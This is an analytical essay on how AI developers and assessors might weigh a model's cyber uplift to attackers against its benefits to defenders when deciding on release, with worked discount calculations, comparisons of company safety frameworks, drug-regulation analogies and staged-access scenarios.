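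Skill at exploitation still has some defensive value. In Echo's test, the models rated 55 findings as high or critical, and automated attempts to demonstrate them confirmed 31 at high severity. A maintainer with hundreds of reports could use these demonstrations to decide what to fix first. But attackers can use the same skill on publicly known flaws. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 known vulnerabilities in Linux and developed 948 working exploits that give an intruder greater privileges. Finding every unknown flaw in Linux would not protect a machine whose owner hadn't installed the existing patches.

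Attacks can also be expensive for reasons that have little to do with finding flaws. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton estimated that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, very likely cost the attackers much more than the defenders. Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows, but its makers also had to understand the plant's machinery well enough to damage it precisely. Slayton attributes much of attackers' success elsewhere to poor management by defenders and to the simpler goals attackers usually have.

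Stuxnet is a good counterexample to the belief that cyber offense is always cheaper than defense, but it is a poor guide to ransomware, where attackers can use the same method on thousands of victims. High costs also don't necessarily deter anyone. Slayton estimated that each side in the Stuxnet case valued its goal at around a hundred times what it spent, so even a large change in cost might not have altered either side's decision. AI could also lower the cost of the specialised engineering such attacks require, which would remove part of the defenders' advantage.

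### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it expected other companies to develop similar models soon and thought no company yet had strong enough safeguards to release one safely. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model illustrates how much a head start can help defenders. Suppose each side can find 100 of a program's 1,000 flaws a month, and defenders fix theirs immediately. If both start together, the number of flaws attackers can use peaks at 250. If defenders start three months earlier, it peaks at about 122. The benefit in practice will be smaller when fixes are slow, and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November.

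Mozilla was well placed to use its head start because it had already built a system for finding, checking and tracking bugs with an older model. When it got access to Mythos Preview, it could use the new model in that system immediately. More than 100 people then contributed code to the fixes.

There is some evidence that attackers with older models couldn't have found the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The sample is small, and the result may partly reflect how long and how skilfully the researchers ran the models. In any case, more capable models were on sale by autumn.

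A head start may help defenders very little in fields where the dangers they find have no good fix. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI model that predicts the behavior of proteins. Even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

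### The transition and the long run

Even if defenders eventually find nearly every flaw, they must first pass through the middle of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table, where attackers have the most usable flaws. Suppose each side starts with no known flaws and finds 100 a month in the program with 1,000. Over the ten months it takes to find them all, attackers have an average of 167 usable flaws and a peak of 250. If AI progress is twice as fast, the average and the peak stay the same but the period lasts only five months, so faster progress is better for defenders in this example.

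Slow repairs weaken that argument. If every fix takes two months to reach users, the peak number of usable flaws rises from 250 to 360 at the original pace, and to 490 when both sides work twice as fast. The danger still ends sooner at the faster pace, and the sum of usable flaws across all months falls by about a quarter, compared with half when fixes are instant. But the higher peak matters if a surge of attacks does more harm than the same number spread over a year.

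Martin reported record patching and no surge in attacks by late September 2026. The absence of a surge doesn't prove that defenders were getting through the transition safely, because attackers may have been finding flaws they hadn't yet used, or using some without anyone noticing. November's rise in attacks isn't clear evidence against Mozilla's optimism either. Those attacks relied on known weaknesses, so finding more unknown flaws would not have prevented them.

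Organisations might one day use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they buy, without waiting for the vendor. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron speculate about this in their Schneier on Security essay, and ask who would be liable if such a patch broke something.

Lohn doubts that deciding which side has the advantage is very useful, since the goal is to shift the balance toward defense either way. An assessor deciding whether to release a model can't avoid the question as easily, but people can control some of the conditions that favor defense. In the faster version of the example, getting fixes to users in one month instead of two would lower the peak from 490 to 360.

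## Rules for combining both gains in a release decision

Suppose testers find that an AI model gives attackers and defenders 100 units of uplift each. One unit is $10 million of harm a year that attackers would add, or defenders would prevent, if the uplift took full effect. An assessor must use these two numbers to advise on whether to release the model.

Late patches, organisations that can't use the tools and displaced attacks all reduce what defenders get. Suppose 40 percent of their gains arrive in time, half of those reach the organisations at risk, and half of what remains stops attacks instead of moving them elsewhere. The harm prevented is then

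100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 units

The same test results can accompany a net harm or a net benefit, depending on how much of the attackers' gains turn into harm. If 30 percent do, the model adds 30 units of harm and prevents 10, for a net harm of 20 units, or $200 million a year. If only 5 percent do, the model adds 5 units and prevents 10, for a net benefit of 5 units.

An assessor who discounted only the defenders' gains would subtract the defenders' 10 units from the attackers' full 100 and report 90 units of net harm. That overstates the harm by 70 units in the first case and 95 in the second. Subtracting with no discounts is wrong by only 20 units and 5. In this example, discounting only defense produces the larger error unless more than 55 percent of the attackers' gains turn into harm. A careful study of defenders' difficulties can therefore make an assessment worse if nobody also studies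 attackers' difficulties.

### Discounts on offense

Attackers also lose some of their uplift at each stage. Suppose 80 percent of it gets past the model's safeguards, 75 percent of that still works on monitored systems, and half of that leads to harm because gangs lack the people to exploit every break-in. Multiplying these gives the 30 percent in the first case.

If attackers could get five sixths of the same uplift from a model already on sale, the new model would add only 5 of the 30 units of harm. That would turn a net harm of 20 units into a net benefit of 5. But defenders can buy the older model too. If it would also give them five sixths of their gains, the new model would prevent only 1.7 units of harm, leaving a net harm of 3.3 units. An assessor who accounts for the older model for attackers but not for defenders will make the new model look much safer than it is.

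Little evidence exists on how much offensive uplift turns into harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) attempts to measure it in misuse cases from December 2025 through August 2026. It describes uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, and considers the attack's speed, scale and depth. This is much closer to a realised effect than a test score is. But a company's known cases can't show what share of all offensive uplift causes harm, because they leave out attackers the company never noticed.

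In the same report's assessment, AI adds more risk across the whole course of an attack than in writing exploits. A test of exploit writing alone would therefore miss part of the uplift. A discount between 0 and 1 could not restore the missing part, so the assessor would need to test the other stages too.

### Counting one weakness twice

Multiplying the three defensive discounts in the example works because each applies to what remains after the previous one. An assessor who takes the discounts from separate studies may count the same weakness twice. One study might find that 60 of the 100 units arrive too late, and another that 50 never reach the organisations at risk. Multiplying the two results leaves 20 units, but this assumes that lateness is unrelated to who receives the help.

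Organisations with too few staff are often the ones that patch late. If all 50 units that never reach the organisations at risk are among the 60 that count as late, the other 40 reach those organisations in time, and displacement reduces them to 20. The model then prevents twice as much harm as the assessor estimated. If 30 percent of offensive gains turn into harm, the net harm is 10 units instead of 20.

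Multiplying can also overstate the benefit, because timely patches might go mostly to well-run companies that were in little danger. If only 10 of the 40 timely units reach organisations at risk, 5 remain after displacement.

The assessor can avoid both errors by asking what share of the *timely* gains reaches the organisations at risk. Measuring the final result is better still. Suppose a trial finds that an AI service prevented 20 units of losses at the schools that used it. That figure already reflects slow patching and missing staff, so only the displacement discount still applies, which leaves 10 units. Applying all three discounts would count slow patching and missing staff twice and leave only 2 units.

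### Six rules applied to one model

To compare rules, the assessor needs to know what kinds of harm are involved. Suppose 90 units of the attackers' uplift help with ordinary break-ins and 10 with sabotaging a power grid, while all the defenders' uplift concerns ordinary break-ins. A successful grid attack would cost $10 billion.

If 30 percent of offensive gains turn into harm, the model adds 27 units of ordinary harm and 3 units of sabotage, which is equivalent to a 3 in 1,000 chance of losing the grid each year. If 5 percent do, it adds 4.5 units of ordinary harm and 0.5 units of sabotage, or a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing the grid each year.

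| Rule | If 30% of offensive gains turn into harm | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 100 − 100 = 0: release | 100 − 100 = 0: release |
| Ratio of measured gains, at least 1 | 100/100 = 1: release | 100/100 = 1: release |
| Subtraction after discounts | 20 units of harm: withhold | 5 units of benefit: release |
| Netting within each threat scenario | 17 of harm from break-ins, 3 from sabotage: withhold | 5.5 of benefit on break-ins, 0.5 of harm from sabotage: withhold or restrict |
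| Sabotage counts 20 times | 77 units of harm: withhold | 4.5 units of harm: withhold |
| No more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing the grid | 3 in 1,000: withhold | 1 in 2,000: release |

Plain subtraction is appealing mainly because it needs only two test scores. It gives zero in both columns because it uses no information about the outside world.

A ratio has the same problem if the assessor uses measured gains, and it also doesn't show the size of the net benefit. A model that prevents 2 units of harm and adds 1 has a ratio of 2. One that prevents 150 and adds 100 has a ratio of only 1.5, though its net benefit is 50 times as large. Ratios also depend on how the assessor classifies side effects. Suppose that, in the 5 percent case, defenders' AI agents cause 2 units of outages. The net benefit is 3 units however the outages are classified, but the ratio is 10 to 7 if they count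 as extra harm and 8 to 5 if they are subtracted from the benefit.

Subtracting one side's discounted gain from the other's gives the best estimate of the total effect if the discounts are accurate. This requires estimating every discount on both sides, and the result can look precise even when those estimates are little better than guesses. It also lets savings on ordinary break-ins offset a higher chance of a blackout, even though the blackout may hit people who got none of the savings.

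Netting within each threat scenario prevents that. In the 5 percent case, it shows a small increase in sabotage risk that is not visible in the total. Refusing to release a model that prevents $55 million of net losses from break-ins because it adds $5 million of expected losses from sabotage seems excessive, but there may be a better option than releasing it unchanged. If the company could block help with sabotage by giving up 1 unit of defensive benefit, the model would prevent 9 units of harm and add 4.5, all from ordinary break-ins. The net benefit would fall only from 5 units to 4.5. Anyone who gives sabotage more than twice the weight of ordinary losses should prefer the restricted model.

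This rule is weak because its result depends on how the assessor divides up the threats. If all cyberattacks count as one scenario, the sabotage is again hidden in the total. If every industry is a separate scenario, nearly any useful model will make at least one industry worse off.

Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes requires someone to choose the weight, and no test can determine which weight is right. In the 5 percent case, the two sides balance when sabotage counts 11 times as much as ordinary losses, so the model is acceptable at a weight of 10 and unacceptable at 12. The same weight must apply to any disasters that the model helps defenders prevent.

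In the 5 percent case, a harm threshold that no benefit can offset permits a release that two of the other rules reject, even though it often sounds like the strictest rule. It requires an estimate of how likely a very rare event is and a limit that people will accept. If the estimate is close to the limit, a small error can reverse the decision. A model also passes no matter how much ordinary fraud it adds, as long as it doesn't increase the risk to the grid. Ten models that each add a 1 in 2,000 chance of the rare event per year would all pass, though together they would add about 1 in 200.

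The threshold can also block a model that makes the disaster less likely. Suppose a model adds a 2 in 1,000 chance of sabotage by helping attackers and removes a 5 in 1,000 chance by helping grid operators. A limit on the net change within that scenario would let the model through, but the assessor must then be confident that the operators will use it.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

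Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to judge risk by comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that the important quantity for an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, is its marginal risk. This is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search. Their method has six steps:

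1. identify the threat;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defenses that already exist;
4. look for evidence of added risk;
5. judge how easily people could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The assessor therefore has to account for defenses separately for each threat, much as when netting within scenarios. A large number of AI-written scam emails might add little risk if existing email filters and browser warnings stop most of them, but those protections would not reduce the marginal risk from biological weapons.

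An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in an earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute risk, but they have serious doubts about using competitors as the baseline.

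By October 2025, at least six companies had referred explicitly or implicitly to this kind of comparison in their safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a rival had released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards alone would do little to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues reply that, for misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because the two models may have complementary strengths.

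Companies also know little about each other's models. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards may weaken its own protections as a result. Some harms also grow with the number of users, whatever rivals do. If one model gives dangerous medical advice, a second model with equally weak safeguards exposes more people to such advice.

Even accurate comparisons can allow risk to build up. If ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 2 percent to existing harm, each can fairly call its own contribution small, but total harm rises by about 22 percent. Williams and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where it's hard to imagine an airline getting permission to lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does use comparisons, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe overall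 as existing ones.

A company that uses both marginal risk and defensive credit also has to apply the same baseline to attackers and defenders, as in the earlier calculation where 5 units of benefit became 3.3 units of harm.

### What the frameworks allow

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include the largest AI developers, says that companies must weigh the benefits their models provide to defenders. It doesn't provide a formula, and companies consider these benefits at different points in their frameworks.

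The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is closest to a harm threshold. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model that reaches its High capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. This test considers the remaining risk without subtracting benefits from it, though "safe enough" leaves room for judgment.

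OpenAI considers reversibility earlier, when it chooses which dangers to track. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists severity and being "hard to reverse" among OpenAI's five criteria. The framework may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its upcoming Astra model. Less than two weeks later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

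In February 2026, Anthropic moved from a risk threshold toward weighing benefits. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original policy specified the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed it to pause if it couldn't put them in place. The April edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while careless rivals continued, the world could become less safe. The company now aims to ensure that its models do more good than harm. One of its thresholds concerns AI sabotage that would "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

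Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company assesses the absolute risk remaining from each threat, then the overall risk, and finally whether the benefits justify the risks. A benefit in one field can therefore offset a risk in another, but only after readers have seen each risk separately. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the trust that oversees the company must all approve the report.

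Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put this into practice. Webull reports that the company concluded its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", while acknowledging that the balance could change as they grew more capable. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), lists the benefits Anthropic claimed, including Project Glasswing, support for safety legislation and publishing information about its models. Most of these are benefits of having Anthropic in the industry. An assessor can't easily measure the benefits of a state bill and a patched browser in the same unit.

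thezvi also points out that the report didn't include cyber risk among its main threats, apparently because Anthropic didn't consider it catastrophic enough by itself. That leaves an imbalance if Glasswing counts as a benefit and the matching help to attackers appears nowhere among the costs. The blogger's broader objection is that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether its own business passes the test. The criticism would apply to any company that both estimates the discounts and profits from the release.

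Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets benefits count in a narrower decision. Williams and colleagues quote a provision that allows the company to adjust its recommended security for a model's weights if the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Published weights can't be recalled, so under this provision benefits can influence one of the least reversible choices a developer can make. The framework's cyber threshold refers to expected harm "at severe scale", so it depends more on how severe the harm is than on whether it is permanent.

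Meta's February 2025 framework combines two of the six rules. Meta considers potential benefits when deciding how to release a model that falls below its critical threshold, but the threshold itself depends on whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. One of Meta's cyber thresholds, as reproduced by the Frontier Model Forum, covers a model that can find and exploit critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". By this definition, the same model would be less dangerous if defenders found and patched zero-days faster.

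Microsoft and Amazon compare a model's uplift with what existing tools already provide. This lowers the estimate of offensive uplift, but it does not replace an estimate of how much the model helps defenders.

Companies can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable before they proceed, but the Code contains no formula for weighing benefits against those risks. Being hard to reverse is one of the characteristics that help identify a risk as systemic. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code appears to permit comparisons with open models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft, but is less clear about comparisons for other safety risks.

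| Framework | Where benefits can count | How irreversible harm enters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No separate subtraction in the test for deployment | As a criterion for choosing which capabilities to track |
| Anthropic, 2026 | After the assessment of each threat and of overall risk | In a threshold for sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | In setting security for model weights, if open release is worth the risk | Through severity in the cyber threshold |
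| Meta, February 2025 | In choosing how to release a model below the critical threshold | Through a threshold for catastrophic outcomes |
| EU Code, 2025 | No set formula when deciding whether a risk is acceptable | As a characteristic used to identify systemic risks |

None of these frameworks prescribes symmetric crediting, but a company that weighs benefits without publishing its discounts could still use it, and outsiders couldn't tell.

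### How regulators weigh medicines

Drug regulators have long weighed benefits against risks of very different kinds. They approve a medicine for a stated use if they judge that its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. They consider how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist, so they are partly judging what the medicine adds to those treatments. They may accept a severe side effect in a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer but not in one for hay fever.

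Thalidomide shows why the stated use matters. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. American regulators later approved it for a complication of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from anyone who was pregnant. They approved the uses in which it did more good than harm and restricted the rest, instead of adding up its good and bad effects across all possible users. An AI company might similarly provide help with patching but not with sabotage.

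Medicine also shows how measured uplift can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking encainide or flecainide died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo. Counting the flaws that a model finds is a similarly indirect measure.

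The comparison with medicine breaks down over who bears the risk. A patient who accepts a drug's side effects usually stands to gain from it, whereas a school that suffers an AI-assisted break-in may get nothing from the model, and nobody asked for its consent. Opioid painkillers are a closer match, since they relieve patients' pain but can kill people who obtain them without a prescription. Regulators have had to consider those people too, and the history of opioid addiction in the United States shows how badly an approval can go when the harm to others is larger than expected.

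Regulators also have large trials that measure the actual outcome before general sale. An AI company could run a trial of a defensive service, but it can't ethically give a new model to randomly chosen criminals and count their victims, so the offensive discount will always be harder to measure directly.

### How staged access changes the sum

A company can release a model in stages, beginning with the defenders it has vetted. This changes how much of each side's uplift takes effect, so the assessor needs a new calculation for each stage. Suppose 30 percent of offensive gains would turn into harm if everyone got the model at once. The table gives invented yearly figures for three arrangements:

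| Who has access | Harm added | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no head start | 30 | 10 | 20 units of harm |
| Vetted defenders only | 1 | 6 | 5 units of benefit |
| Everyone, after vetted defenders have had a head start | 15 | 8 | 7 units of harm |

Restricting access removes nearly all of the harm but only 40 percent of the benefit, because software makers' repairs also protect people who don't have the model. The head start on repairs also makes the later general release less harmful, since attackers find fewer flaws left to exploit.

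A decision to move from vetted access to general release should compare the changes that step would make, not the totals of 15 and 8. Vetted access already prevents 6 units and adds 1, so opening the model to everyone would prevent only 2 more units and add 14 more. An assessor who counted the first 6 units of benefit again would greatly understate the net harm of this step.

Harm under vetted access is 1 unit rather than zero because vetting is imperfect. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials and that trustworthy organisations can employ untrustworthy people. thezvi describes an incident from Anthropic's risk report in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed their conversation records and judged the risk low.

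Vetting can also shut out small organisations that lack the staff to meet its requirements, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. If the vetted companies protected only themselves, they might prevent 2 units of harm instead of 6, and the net benefit would fall from 5 units to 1. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether the first users are software makers whose repairs reach everyone or large firms that only want better protection for themselves.

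### What to report when the discounts are unknown

In practice, an assessor won't know that exactly 40 percent of defensive gains arrive in time. Suppose the evidence supports only these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive gains that arrive in time | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that reach organisations at risk | 30% | 70% |
| Share of those that survive displacement | 40% | 80% |
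| Offensive gains that turn into harm | 5% | 30% |

Multiplying the three low defensive figures leaves 2.4 units of prevented harm, and multiplying the three high ones leaves about 34. Depending on the offensive discount, the net result could be anything from 28 units of harm to 29 units of benefit. If the low figures are independent, they are unlikely to all be right, but a shortage of security staff could lower several of them at once. An assessor who reported only the midpoint would hide the uncertainty about whether the model does more harm than good.

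A break-even value is more useful. If D and O are the measured defensive and offensive uplift, and d is the combined defensive discount, the two sides balance when the share of offensive uplift that turns into harm is

D × d / O

With 100 units of uplift on each side and a defensive discount of 0.1, the break-even share is 10 percent. The decision maker then has to judge whether more or less than a tenth of the attackers' uplift will turn into harm, which is easier than estimating the exact share. If testers had measured 200 units of defensive uplift, the break-even share would be 20 percent.

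The same method can be used to find which improvements could make a release acceptable. If 30 percent of offensive gains turn into harm and the other two defensive discounts stay at 50 percent each, defenders would need 120 percent of their gains to arrive in time to break even, which is impossible however fast they patch. They could break even if 80 percent of their gains arrived in time and displacement removed only 25 percent of the effect instead of 50 percent. If only 5 percent of offensive gains turn into harm and both discounts are 50 percent, defenders break even when 20 percent of their gains arrive in time.

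The assessor should report these break-even values alongside the ranges, separately for each threat scenario, and name the baseline for both sides. Identifying which measurement would settle the decision also helps. If 10 units is roughly right for defense, narrowing the offensive range from 5–30 percent to 5–8 percent would justify recommending release under discounted subtraction. Narrowing the estimated share of patches that arrive in time from 20–60 percent to 35–45 percent would leave the answer as uncertain as before.
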